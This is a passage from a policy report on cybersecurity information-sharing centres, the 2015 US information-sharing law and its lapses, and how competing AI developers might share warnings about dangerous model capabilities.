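This trade is worthwhile if the ISAO's members learn something they can use. A company that makes a different pump with the same faulty component could check its own product, perhaps before an attacker does. But a manufacturer can apparently meet the sharing condition by sending the ISAO a copy of its customer notice. That notice may arrive 30 days after the manufacturer learned of the flaw, and it need not include enough technical detail for another company to test for the same problem.

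The FDA also gives up information, because a manufacturer that relies on the relief files nothing under part 806. The agency therefore can't use part 806 reports to count how often companies use the relief. There appear to be no public figures for this, or for how many flaws manufacturers have fixed because of an ISAO's warning.

Sellers of membership understand the appeal of the relief. Medcrypt's *Your postmarket cybersecurity plan, written to pass review and built to run* lists active ISAO participation among the FDA's conditions, and the company sells a licence that offers a disclosure programme and possible relief from part 806 reports. Membership can still be useful, since a small manufacturer might join to avoid paperwork and then set up its first proper process for handling warnings because the FDA's definition of active participation requires one.

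The deadlines were probably the most useful part of the bargain, because they gave hospitals a prompt warning and a fix. The ISAO condition probably leads to some useful sharing, but a company that mainly wants to pay a fee and avoid a report can meet it too easily. The case for the condition has also weakened since 2023, because manufacturers of new devices must now fix critical flaws as soon as possible anyway.

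A stricter condition would require the manufacturer to give other members enough detail to check their own products for the flaw, and to do so before the public notice if those products might share it. The ISAO could then tell the FDA how many warnings it had passed on and how many led to fixes. If a government offered AI developers relief from a minor reporting duty, it could ask for the same in return. It should not waive reports of the most serious flaws, because competitors cannot make a developer fix them.

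## Emergency services: a government-run centre that closed

Fire departments, ambulance services, police forces and emergency managers have little commercial reason to hide a cyberattack from each other, because they won't lose customers if a neighbouring county learns that criminals locked their dispatch computers. The harder problem is finding someone in each department who can read a warning and act on it.

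The emergency services sector has more than 4.6 million career and volunteer workers, according to CISA's *Emergency Services Sector Risk Management Agency*. They work for a very large number of agencies, most of them public. More than 31,000 fire and ambulance organisations alone send incident data to the federal government, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *NERIS surpasses 15 million in all hazards reporting*.

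Few of these agencies have security staff. Most public safety organisations lack the capability to manage their cyber risk, according to the ISAO Standards Organization's entry for a group founded by Motorola Solutions. Motorola sells equipment to these organisations, so it has an interest in that view. State and local public safety agencies rate themselves a little better, averaging 4.59 out of 7 in an annual survey. That score corresponds to partly documented security procedures and compares well with the scores of similar public bodies. But the average may be too high, because volunteer fire companies with nobody in charge of their computers are probably less likely to fill in the survey.

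Attackers can stop these agencies from answering emergencies. In 2024, 24 attacks made US emergency communications systems completely unavailable, according to MS-ISAC and Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Persistent disruptive cyber activity impacting U.S. public safety mission-critical services* (2025). In Kansas, attackers guessed the login for a remote connection that required no second proof of identity, then launched ransomware. First responders had no working communications for much of the day, until the department set up a mobile backup system from the state.

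Eighteen attacks that year disrupted computer-aided dispatch, the software that staff use to send crews to calls. The systems were down for an average of 15 days, but for seven days when defenders had shut them off themselves. Departments that react quickly may also be better prepared in other ways, so the early shutdown may not explain the whole difference. Of the dispatch attacks, 83% began on a city or police network or were a side effect of an attack on one, so a dispatch centre that hears about a break-in on the city's network within the hour has a chance to disconnect before the attack reaches it.

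### A free newsletter

The sector had its own centre, the Emergency Management and Response ISAC (EMR-ISAC), which was free to use. Government employees ran it from Emmitsburg, Maryland, inside the US Fire Administration, part of the federal disaster agency, FEMA.

The centre reached them in three ways, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *EMR — ISAC* (2022). The best known was the InfoGram, a weekly newsletter that started in January 2001 and had more than 186,000 recipients by 2022. The centre also sent bulletins on homeland security when it had something to report. People in leadership positions could apply for more sensitive material, which was unclassified but not public. They read it in a restricted online community on a Homeland Security network, where 27,000 vetted users could look up 17 topics, including explosives, drones and emerging diseases.

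Most of the threat information came through other parts of the Department of Homeland Security. The centre worked with CISA and the department's intelligence office to collect material from federal, state, local and private partners, according to the U.S. Fire Administration.

Little of the InfoGram came from the departments that read it. The issue of 19 December 2024, from the U.S. Fire Administration (2024), had ten items and credited each one to an agency or a news outlet:

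| Subject | Credited source |
|---|---|
| The death of a volunteer firefighter at an assisted living facility | The federal workplace safety institute and the US Fire Administration |
| When to call the 988 crisis line and when to call 911 | The federal mental health agency |
| Building advice after the Maui wildfires | FEMA |
| A webinar on hospital care during shortages | The federal health department |
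| Four items on secure communications and cybersecurity policy | CISA |
| Nebraska's lawsuit against Change Healthcare | The Record |
| The theft of data on 5.6 million people from Ascension | Bleeping Computer |

Some of this was useful. Investigators of the firefighter's death had found that plexiglass installed in place of ordinary window glass hampered the rescue. A fire chief who read that could check similar buildings in town. The Ascension item was less practical. Seven months after the attack, it reported how many people the hospital chain was notifying, but it included no indicators that an ambulance service could search for on its own systems. Health-ISAC had given its members indicators the day after the attack.

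Another issue, from 27 June 2024, opened with a workplace safety rule that regulators had proposed the previous December.

Two issues are a small sample, and there may have been more exchange in the restricted community. The Fire Administration described that community as a place where emergency workers could communicate during critical situations, and it carried material from state and local agencies. But for most of its users, the EMR-ISAC was a news service. Its mission, according to the National Sheriffs' Association's *About the Emergency Services Sector*, was to "collect, analyze, synthesize and disseminate" information to the sector's leaders. The Fire Administration's 2022 introduction explained how to subscribe and apply for access, but not how to report an attack.

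### The closure

In late May 2025 the staff told their partners that the centre would close on 1 June. They wrote that federal agencies were reviewing their programmes for cost and for compliance with the Trump administration's directives, and that the Fire Administration could no longer support the centre (EMR-ISAC, 2025). They added that the information the centre shared was "now available through various open sources" on the fire and emergency services.

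The notice was very short. On 28 May the Fire Administration had still posted nothing about the closure on its website, according to FireRescue1's *USFA to close emergency management information-sharing, analysis center* (2025). Months later, CISA's *Emergency Services Sector* still listed the EMR-ISAC as part of the sector's government coordinating council.

No one appears to have organised a campaign to save the centre, although the same groups lobbied hard for other programmes. When the government closed the National Fire Academy in 2025, leaders of the major fire service organisations urged responders nationwide to contact Congress, according to Firehouse's *Fire Service Officials on Mission to Save National Fire Academy*. The academy was taking applications again in late 2026. In August 2025, associations of counties, cities, mayors, state technology chiefs and sheriffs wrote to congressional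 leaders in support of a different centre, the Multi-State ISAC, according to the National Association of Counties' *NACo sends letter to Capitol Hill urging restoration of MS-ISAC funding*.

The silence may mean that people didn't value the EMR-ISAC much. The International Association of Fire Chiefs' *EMR-ISAC* had earlier called it a critical tool, but praise for a free service is weak evidence of its value. People may also have stayed silent because the centre had no paying members with a contract to defend, and its readers had only a few days to object.

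### Was the reason sound?

The stated reason for the closure was largely correct for the InfoGram, because anyone with enough time could have found all ten items in the December issue on public websites.

But the issue drew on at least seven agencies and outlets, and a volunteer chief with a day job won't find the time to check seven websites every week. One editor in Emmitsburg did the searching for 186,000 people, which probably cost little per reader. In their message, the staff gave no figure for the savings and did not name the open sources that readers should use.

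The reason given for the closure does not apply to the restricted material, which by definition was not available from open sources. The online community ran on a wider Homeland Security network, so it could have continued without the EMR-ISAC. But the centre had vetted applicants and supplied some of the content, and it did not say in its farewell message who would do that work.

Very little of the centre's content came from the departments it served, so the government could say that its material duplicated public sources. If the centre had collected reports of attacks from thousands of dispatch centres, that information would not have been available elsewhere. An AI forum that mostly circulates published research would be just as easy to close.

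### What replaced it

The centre appears to have no direct federal successor. CISA has an *Emergency Services Sector Information-Sharing Initiative*, but it is based on presidential orders from 2013 and was not a response to the closure. The Fire Administration still runs its national incident database, which went live in January 2025 and receives more than 640,000 reports a week. Departments use it to record fires and other emergencies, so a chief could use it to plan for wildfires but not to learn about a stolen password.

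That leaves the trade press, state agencies and two larger organisations that deal with cyber attacks. One belongs to a vendor and is free, and the other is a nonprofit that now charges.

### A centre run by a vendor

Motorola Solutions, which sells radios, command-centre software and security services to police and fire departments, set up the Public Safety Threat Alliance (PSTA) in 2022. CISA recognises it as an ISAO. Membership is free for public safety agencies and for companies that serve them, according to Motorola Solutions' *Public Safety Threat Alliance*. Associate members get a bulletin every two weeks. Full members sign an information sharing agreement and can use a secure portal.

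The alliance had almost 150 members in January 2023, according to Motorola Solutions' *Public Safety Threat Alliance Joins CISA’s Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative*. It does not seem to have published a newer figure. Even several times that number would be a tiny share of the sector.

The PSTA's products resemble those of an ordinary ISAC more than the InfoGram did. Members get analysis, monthly briefings and automated feeds of threat data, according to Motorola Solutions' *PSTA joins Cyber Threat Alliance to expand intelligence capabilities*. The company joined the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security firms that exchange intelligence, in 2026.

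The PSTA also invites departments to email the analysts any suspicious address or file they find, with a Traffic Light Protocol label of their choice. The analysts remove the department's sensitive details and pass the indicator to full members through the portal. The number of departments that send reports is not public.

The bulletin relies mostly on public sources. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *PSTA CyberBytes* (2025) for late October had six items, with links to local news, a Canadian government alert and research by security companies. The analysts added context that a small department could not easily get elsewhere. After describing a ransomware attack on Mentor, Ohio, they noted that it was the 14th on a public safety agency that month. They also urged readers to fix a serious flaw in Microsoft's update software but said they had seen no public safety agency attacked through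 it, which helps a department decide what to do first.

The bulletin was marked TLP:GREEN, which prohibits sharing through public channels, but a copy is on another company's public website. The hospitals' trade association has also made Health-ISAC GREEN reports public.

Motorola's ownership is a more serious problem. The company's head of cybersecurity wrote in Police1 about leading the alliance, and the alliance's web page offers "managed defense" as well as alerts. In the 2025 joint report, the analysts warned that departments struggle to monitor their networks with commercial services "not tailored to public safety systems". Motorola sells security services designed for public safety, so it could benefit from this warning, even though the warning may well be correct.

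If a county discovered that attackers got in through a flaw in its Motorola radio system, its report would go to an address that belongs to Motorola. Motorola would then decide how and when to warn other members, some of whom may be about to buy the same system. If the flaw were in a competitor's product, Motorola could learn about it before the competitor did. The security vendor Medcrypt owns MedISAO, the medical device group, which creates a similar problem, but Medcrypt does not make the devices.

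There is no public evidence that Motorola has hidden or exploited a report. Its analysts have published figures that don't help sales, such as a 12% fall in attacks on US public safety in 2024, although they gave more prominence to a 60% rise in attacks on the most critical systems. Both figures depend on a broad definition of public safety incidents that includes attacks on city governments. For 2025, Motorola Solutions' *Protecting the Frontline* reported a 17% rise worldwide.

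The alliance would be easier to trust if its members elected a board, Motorola's sales staff could not see reports, and an outside body such as CISA received any report about Motorola's products at the same time as the company.

### The Multi-State ISAC starts charging

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments, including many police departments and the cities and counties whose networks support dispatch centres. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, runs it. Federal funding kept membership free for about 20 years.

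Unlike the EMR-ISAC, it collects much of its own evidence. It receives data from sensors on members' networks and from security software on roughly 400,000 of their devices, and its staff investigate break-ins. When they help one government with an attack that looks new, they can send an alert to all the others.

The government withdrew its support in stages during 2025. In February it cut about $1 million for election security, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding and thousands* (2026) and the outlet's earlier coverage. In March it cut another $10 million, about half the centre's budget, for work it called redundant. In August it barred states from spending federal cybersecurity grants on membership. The remaining agreement expired on 30 September.

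"Redundant" was a weaker argument here than it was for the InfoGram. No public website carries live data from the networks of county governments.

CIS had introduced fees in June 2025, and it spent roughly $1 million a month that year to keep services running. On the day the federal money ended, the centre had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so about 30% had stayed. They included 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 local bodies that had joined directly, and another 2,895 that were covered because their states had paid for everyone.

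The fall in membership overstates the damage in some ways. Membership used to be free, so the old total included governments that rarely used the services, and CIS began removing inactive members first. The new total also leaves out eligible organisations that haven't enrolled. Texas's statewide membership opens the centre to more than 6,000 organisations, according to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. That is more than twice as many as had enrolled through all 15 statewide memberships in June.

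The centre has also lost a smaller share of its data than of its members. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) reports only slight dips in the data it receives from sensors and devices, and its *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* calls the effect on its intelligence "minimal", though CIS is assessing a product it is trying to sell. Robert Beach, a city technology chief on the centre's executive committee, told Cybersecurity Dive that the $10 million cut had a "very dramatic impact" on the centre's work, including some of its threat intelligence. CIS has since cut staff too. But if the data did hold up, most of the members who left had been receiving warnings and contributing little, so their departure hurts them more than it hurts the centre.

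States left for different reasons. Washington State cited its budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the price. Colorado and Michigan also left. Connecticut paid but was unsure whether it could keep paying.

Governments with annual budgets below $25 million can apply for a free first year of membership, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). In June, 254 of the 1,592 members in that group were getting free or discounted membership. CIS has also announced a free tier, MS-ISAC Connect, that lets any government attend events, talk to its peers and see the data the centre produces. Dues would then mainly pay for services such as monitoring and help after an attack. This is a sensible way to divide the costs, because sending a warning to one more town costs almost nothing,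 while an investigator's time is expensive. However, too many governments may settle for the free tier.

### Depending on one sponsor

Each of these centres started with a single sponsor. The EMR-ISAC was part of a government agency and had no income of its own, so it closed as soon as the agency withdrew its support. The MS-ISAC survived because its parent organisation could cover the costs for a while and because some members valued the service enough to pay. The PSTA still depends on its sponsor, Motorola, which could close it as quickly as the government closed the EMR-ISAC.

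Fees gave the MS-ISAC's members more say. *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026) reports that the centre set up an interim board in the first half of 2026 to represent them. The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) reports that Carlos Kizzee, a senior vice president at the centre, also told county officials that charging fees helped it tailor its services to members.

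The centre still depends on a fairly small number of large payers. By November 2026, 16 states had bought statewide memberships, and when one of them leaves, hundreds of towns can leave too. Texas had paid only until that month. CIS was still providing some subsidies in June, but its chief executive would not say how long they would continue.

Some federal money may return. States can again use federal cybersecurity grants to pay for membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program* reports that Senator Mark Warner has proposed $50 million a year to make the services free again. Free services would bring back many of the small governments, but the centre would again depend on federal money unless members kept paying something.

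The EMR-ISAC's readers got less than a week's notice that it was closing. The leading AI developers could afford to run a forum without public money, but they should still divide the cost so that no single company or agency pays most of it. They should also require a year's notice from any funder that wants to leave, and keep enough in reserve to cover that year.

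## Legal protection and the limits of what it achieves

A well-funded centre still has nothing to pass on if its members' lawyers tell them not to share information. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed much of the legal risk of sharing information about cyberattacks, but it covers little besides cybersecurity, and Congress has let it lapse twice. Even a company that is safe from lawsuits may leave the reporting to others.

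### What a company's lawyer worries about

Suppose a cloud company discovers that attackers entered customers' accounts through a flaw in its login system. Its engineers want to send the details to an ISAC whose members include two competitors. The company's lawyer could object on five grounds.

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Describing a login flaw to a competitor is harmless, but engineers who talk regularly to their rivals may also mention when their next product will be released or how the repair will affect prices. A court could treat that as evidence of an illegal agreement.

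Customers might also sue the company and use the report to argue that it knew about the flaw and did too little. A regulator who saw the report could open an enforcement case. If a copy reached a government agency, a journalist or competitor could request it under freedom of information laws.

The last worry is losing privilege, which keeps a company's confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. A company usually loses the privilege if it shows the communication to an outsider. If an investigator wrote the account of the break-in at the lawyer's request, sending it to the ISAC could allow the customers' lawyers to demand it too. McDermott Will & Schulte's *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026) gives clients a similar warning about security audits, because regulators and litigants can obtain audit reports prepared without privilege.

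The antitrust worry was probably the weakest of the five even before the Act. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Such information is very different from prices or business plans. But the statement could not bind the courts or stop a private company from suing.

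### What the 2015 Act allows and protects

The Act lets companies share two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", for a cybersecurity purpose. A cybersecurity purpose means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or a security flaw.

The legal definition of an indicator is much broader than the network addresses and file fingerprints that security staff usually mean by the word. It includes any information necessary to describe or identify:

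- malicious scanning of a network;
- a security flaw, or a method of exploiting one;
- a method of defeating a security control;
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker;
- the commands by which an attacker controls a machine;
- the actual or potential harm from an incident; or
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law forbids its disclosure.

A defensive measure is an action, device, procedure or technique that detects, prevents or limits a known or suspected threat or flaw, such as a filter rule that blocks a fraudulent email. The definition excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm other people's systems without their consent, such as a program that wipes the attacker's computer.

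Companies may share both kinds of information "notwithstanding any other provision of law", even if a privacy statute, for example, would otherwise forbid it. According to Mondaq, companies needed that wording to be sure that sharing was legal. The recipient must obey any lawful limits that the sender sets. A sender could argue that these limits include a Traffic Light Protocol label, which has no legal force by itself.

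Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information that is not directly related to the threat. It must remove any such information that it knows at the time to be about a specific person, or use software designed to do so. If the indicator is a fraudulent email, the attacker's address and the malicious link can stay, but the names of the employees who received it should usually be removed. If the attacker pretended to be the company's finance director, her name may be part of the threat and could stay.

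The Act has an answer to each of the lawyer's five objections:

| Worry | Protection | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust claims | Private companies may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other deal with a threat, without breaking antitrust law. | They may not fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts, or exchange price information, customer lists or competitive plans. |
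| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss claims against a private company over the sharing or receipt of the information. | The company must follow the Act's rules. Customers can still sue over the underlying break-in. |
| Regulatory use | Governments may not use what a company shares with them to regulate or punish its lawful activities. | The information may inform cybersecurity rules, and regulators may act on evidence from elsewhere. |
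| Public-records requests | Federal and state freedom of information laws do not reach the shared information. | The company's other records and reports may still be open to requests. |
| Loss of privilege | A company does not waive privilege or trade secret protection by giving the information to the federal government. | The Act makes no equivalent promise about sharing with another company. |

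The cloud company's customers can't sue it for telling the ISAC about the flaw, but they can still sue it over the flaw itself. Because the ISAC is private, the company should send it a technical description but not its lawyer's memo. The federal privilege for patient safety work gives stronger protection in this respect, since it can keep a hospital's candid analysis out of court.

The liability protection also depends on where the information goes. It applies when private organisations, ISACs, and state and local governments share with each other, or when they share with federal agencies through the government's automated exchange, according to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Participant Protections*. A company that sends the same material straight to an FBI agent is still allowed to share it, but is generally not protected from lawsuits for doing so. CISA's *Non-Federal Entity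 Guidance* (2023), the official guidance from the homeland security and justice departments, covers such direct contacts separately.

All of this is voluntary. The Act does not require companies to share information or to act on a warning, and it does not make them liable for choosing not to take part.

### Would the Act cover a warning about a dangerous AI model?

The Act would treat information that an AI developer could learn about its own model very differently depending on the kind of information. No court appears to have ruled on any of these situations, so the answers below are interpretations of the Act's definitions.

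| What the developer finds | Would the Act cover a warning to rivals? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are trying to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it works | Almost certainly | This is an ordinary attack on an information system. |
| The model has found an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system | Yes, as far as the flaw is concerned | A security flaw is an indicator. |
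| The model can carry out a long attack on a test network with little human help | Doubtful | The techniques may be indicators, but a general capability is neither an attack nor a flaw. |
| A new way of wording requests gets past the model's refusal to help with weapons | Arguable | It depends on whether the refusal is a "security control". |
| The model gives novices useful help in producing a pathogen | Almost certainly not | The danger is to people and not to information systems. |

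The fourth case is the hardest. The Act defines a security control as one that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A model's refusal to discuss pathogens protects the public, and a user who gets around it does not steal data or stop the computers from working.

The developer could reply that the user has damaged the system's integrity by making it do something its owner prohibited. But the Act also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and a court might decide that a customer who tricks a chatbot has done no more than that.

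The Act is therefore least useful for the findings that could matter most. It strongly protects a warning about an attempted theft but gives almost no protection to one about a biological weapon. An AI-ISAC like the one the US government has planned would have the same gap if it relied on the Act alone.

Sharing outside the Act is still legal in most cases, but ordinary law applies. Developers can probably warn each other about a model's capabilities without much antitrust risk, because a technical warning does not by itself restrain competition. An agreement to all delay their next models until they have a fix is riskier, because competitors would be jointly deciding what to withhold from the market. A forum could reduce the risk by circulating the warning and leaving each company to decide alone how to respond. It could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether the department would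 challenge a planned arrangement.

Lawsuits are a greater danger. If someone used a developer's model to kill people, the victims' families could demand every warning the developer had sent, to show what it knew and when. A cautious lawyer might therefore reduce a frank warning to two vague sentences.

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, the federal programme that can also shield reports of medical device flaws, could fill a small part of the gap. It covers non-public information about physical and computer-based attacks on critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*. A developer might use it to tell the government that a model could help someone sabotage a water plant. The programme protects information companies submit to the government, so it would not cover a direct warning to a rival developer.

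A section of the House's defence policy bill would amend the Act to define AI and address AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The change should help defenders who use AI to find flaws, but it does not appear to extend the Act's protections to biological or chemical dangers.

A more useful amendment would add a third kind of protected information, covering AI capabilities that could cause large-scale harm and ways around the safeguards against them. It should protect a developer from legal claims about sending a warning, but not from claims about releasing the dangerous model. It should also leave intact any duty to report serious incidents.

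### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress gave the Act a life of ten years. It has since renewed the Act only for short periods:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended, and the Act lapsed as a government shutdown began. |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress ended the shutdown and restored the Act until 30 January 2026. |
| Early 2026 | The Act lapsed again for a short time, and Congress then extended it to 30 September. |
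| 8 August 2026 | The Senate passed a temporary funding bill that extended the Act to 11 December. |
| 1 September 2026 | The House passed the same bill by 370 votes to 48. |

MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions* reports the two votes. On 23 November 2026 the Act was in force but had 18 days left, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

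Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes the efforts to renew the cyber information-sharing law as bipartisan, apart from the opposition of Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Paul insists that a long-term renewal include a free speech provision.

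The House's defence bill would extend the Act to 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November in support. But the Senate had not begun to debate its own version. A vote to start debate failed in July by 50 to 46, partly because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran, an issue unrelated to information sharing.

A short lapse in the law does not make sharing illegal, and an ISAC's membership contract still binds its members. But the contract can't stop an outsider from suing or exempt a document from a freedom of information request. An expert interviewed by Security Magazine said that the longer a lapse lasts, the more likely someone is to sue a company for continuing to share. The expert added that companies may never report what they hold back during a lapse, because the information will be out of date by the time the law returns. There appears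 to be no public count of how much sharing stopped during either lapse.

Uncertainty about whether the law will last can also damage new projects. In 2026 the Treasury Department set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to help companies and agencies find and fix software flaws quickly as AI makes attacks easier. According to Federal News Network, industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depended on the Act's protections. The associations were lobbying for an extension, but their claim is plausible because a company will hesitate to build a reporting process around a law that could expire in weeks.

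An AI forum should plan for the same problem. Its contract could specify which information members will keep sharing if the legal protection lapses, so that they don't have to negotiate this during an emergency.

### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

Companies also meet government officials in groups to discuss and plan for threats. For nearly 20 years they did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) established in 2006. Its members included the coordinating councils that represent sectors such as health care.

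CIPAC existed mainly to get around the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires a group that gives an agency collective advice to announce its meetings and open them to the public. A power company would be unwise to describe its weak points in public. DHS exempted CIPAC from the act, so its members could meet in private.

The Trump administration ended CIPAC in March 2025 under an executive order issued the month before, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the administration gave little explanation beyond vague statements that CIPAC was too inflexible. Some sectors then stopped discussing sensitive subjects with the government. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, reports that the oil and gas industry withheld its cyber working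 group's findings until DHS could restore legal protections.

DHS launched a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), on 1 July 2026. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported from the official notice that it has the same exemption from the transparency law. Besides councils for single sectors, it allows councils for regions, industries that span several sectors, and problems that several sectors share. It will run in two-year terms and end if DHS does not renew it.

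The government also has more control over who takes part. Under CIPAC, each industry chose its own representatives, but CISA's director must approve the members of ANCHOR-CI's councils and can appoint others. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official, warns that this could make the councils less independent and their discussions less candid. The official notice left out most of the rules on ethics, record-keeping and procedure in CIPAC's charter.

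The main complaint about ANCHOR-CI concerns liability. According to Smart Cities Dive, it lacks the protections that CIPAC gave companies. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, told the outlet that industry leaders had "counted on" the old protections to talk candidly. A director at WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, was also concerned. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes the lost protection as a shield against antitrust and regulatory exposure.

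DHS does not appear to have answered this complaint directly. In January a former DHS official told CyberScoop's *Sources* that liability was one of the last unresolved issues, while a DHS spokesperson said only that talk of an imminent announcement was "premature". In July the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, called ANCHOR-CI a "game changer", but the remarks quoted by AFCEA, a defence and security association, do not mention liability.

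CIPAC probably never provided the protection that companies say they have lost. In its answers to common questions about CIPAC, CISA (2024) describes closed meetings but no protection from lawsuits. It also warns that CIPAC's records were subject to freedom of information requests, although some could qualify for an exemption, and that a state might have to release records it held. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee calls it a common misconception that the exemption kept records secret. FDD's analysts concluded that ANCHOR-CI preserved CIPAC's legal protections, which fits this evidence better than the companies' complaint does.

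The former DHS official made another questionable claim, that the 2015 Act covers only "one to one" conversations between a company and the government. According to CISA's page on the Act, the liability protection also covers private organisations that share with each other. The official may have had broader discussions in mind. If a chief executive tells a meeting that the whole industry depends on one fragile supplier, her statement may not count as an "indicator", in which case the Act would not protect her.

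Still, a company's lawyer who believes that CIPAC gave legal protection and ANCHOR-CI does not will tell his client to say less, whether or not he is right. DHS could help at little expense by publishing a list of which laws protect which kinds of discussion. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) also suggests that Congress could itself create a new legal framework for confidential discussions, which would be harder for one secretary to abolish.

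Companies could still send the government warnings after the loss of CIPAC. According to CISA, a meeting held only to provide information was not advisory and did not need CIPAC's exemption. A forum of AI developers could therefore brief officials on a dangerous capability without joining such a council. It would need an exemption only if an agency wanted its members' collective advice in private.

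### The exchange that lost its users

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service run by CISA, is a good test of whether legal protection is enough. Government and private computers use it to send each other indicators in the standard STIX and TAXII formats. Participants that follow the rules get the 2015 Act's liability and privacy protections. Other participants do not learn who sent an indicator unless the sender agrees, according to *Information Sharing and Awareness*.

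AIS removes most of the lawyer's objections and also hides the company's name. Yet the DHS inspector general reported in 2024 that the numbers of participants and of indicators they shared had fallen steeply since 2020. The Act was in force for that whole period, so a lack of legal protection can't explain the fall. If legal risk were the main obstacle to sharing, companies' use of AIS should have grown.

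Poor information quality probably explains some of the decline. An earlier audit by the same office found that many indicators came with too little context for recipients to act on. A security team that receives a thousand network addresses, without being told who used them or how, must either block them all and risk cutting off legitimate traffic, or spend days checking them. A smaller exchange with better explanations could be more useful, so the decline in volume overstates the loss to defenders. The decline still shows that companies will not use a service merely because it is legally safe.

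### Free riding

A company may also stay silent because reporting burdens it and mostly helps others. Suppose six AI developers belong to a forum and each has one finding to report. A company that writes a report loses 10, in staff time, embarrassment and legal risk, and each of the other five gains 4. The others gain 20 in total, so the group is better off by 10, but the reporting company bears the whole loss.

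If all six report, each pays 10 and receives five reports worth 20, for a net gain of 10. But any one of them could do even better by keeping quiet:

| | The other five report | The other five stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports | 20 − 10 = 10 | −10 |
| The developer stays silent | 20 | 0 |

The developer gains 10 by staying silent, whatever the others do. If all six reason this way, nobody reports and they all get nothing, although each could have had 10. Economists call this free riding.

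Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing information on computer systems security*, reached a similar conclusion with a more general model of ISACs. In their model, sharing lets companies reach the same level of security for less money, but without suitable incentives each company will try to rely on what the others spend and refuse to share. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that sharing is more valuable in industries where companies sell similar products. That is encouraging for AI developers, whose products are similar, but both results come from mathematical models, not records of how ISAC members behaved.

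Legal protection reduces what an author loses by filing a report, but the author still loses something. If the loss is 10 units and legal risk accounts for 6 of them, complete legal protection cuts the loss to 4 and raises the group's net gain from each report from 10 to 16.

Now suppose the forum sends reports only to members that contribute. A silent developer gets 0, while one that reports along with the other five gets 10. Reporting is worthwhile if at least three others report, since three reports are worth 12 and two are worth only 8. With the legal shield, two others are enough. Protection and reciprocity therefore work better together than either does alone.

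Reciprocity is hard to enforce because a developer that hides a finding looks the same as one that has found nothing. Suppose the six exchange reports in repeated rounds, and the forum permanently expels any developer it catches hiding one. If each round is worth nine-tenths as much to a developer as the round before, its future gains from membership are worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90. Hiding a report saves 10, so a developer will report if its chance of being caught is above 10/90, or about 11%. Outside testers could raise the chance that high, because they might find the same problem.

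The threat of expulsion is much less effective at getting developers to make the most damaging reports. If admitting a failure would cost a developer 100, perhaps because customers would leave, it will keep quiet even if it is certain to lose its membership. These may be the failures that other developers most need to know about.

The forum should still send urgent warnings to developers that contribute nothing, as it should to non-members, because a missed warning could endanger everyone. It could instead withhold other benefits, such as shared testing tools or a vote on its rules.

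The forum could also make reporting more rewarding. The IT-ISAC member that reported a suspicious network address got back a much fuller account of the attack, and the FDA offers device makers relief from some paperwork. Such rewards could easily cover a cost of 10 but are unlikely to cover one of 100. For failures that serious, a legal duty to tell an authority would probably achieve more than any benefit the forum could offer.

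## How AI developers share risk information now

Six competing AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange information about the risks of their models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. Their agreement covers dangers that the 2015 Act largely doesn't cover, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. But outsiders can't tell how much the companies share. Since July 2025, officials, researchers and three of the six companies have proposed other bodies.

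### The agreement of March 2025

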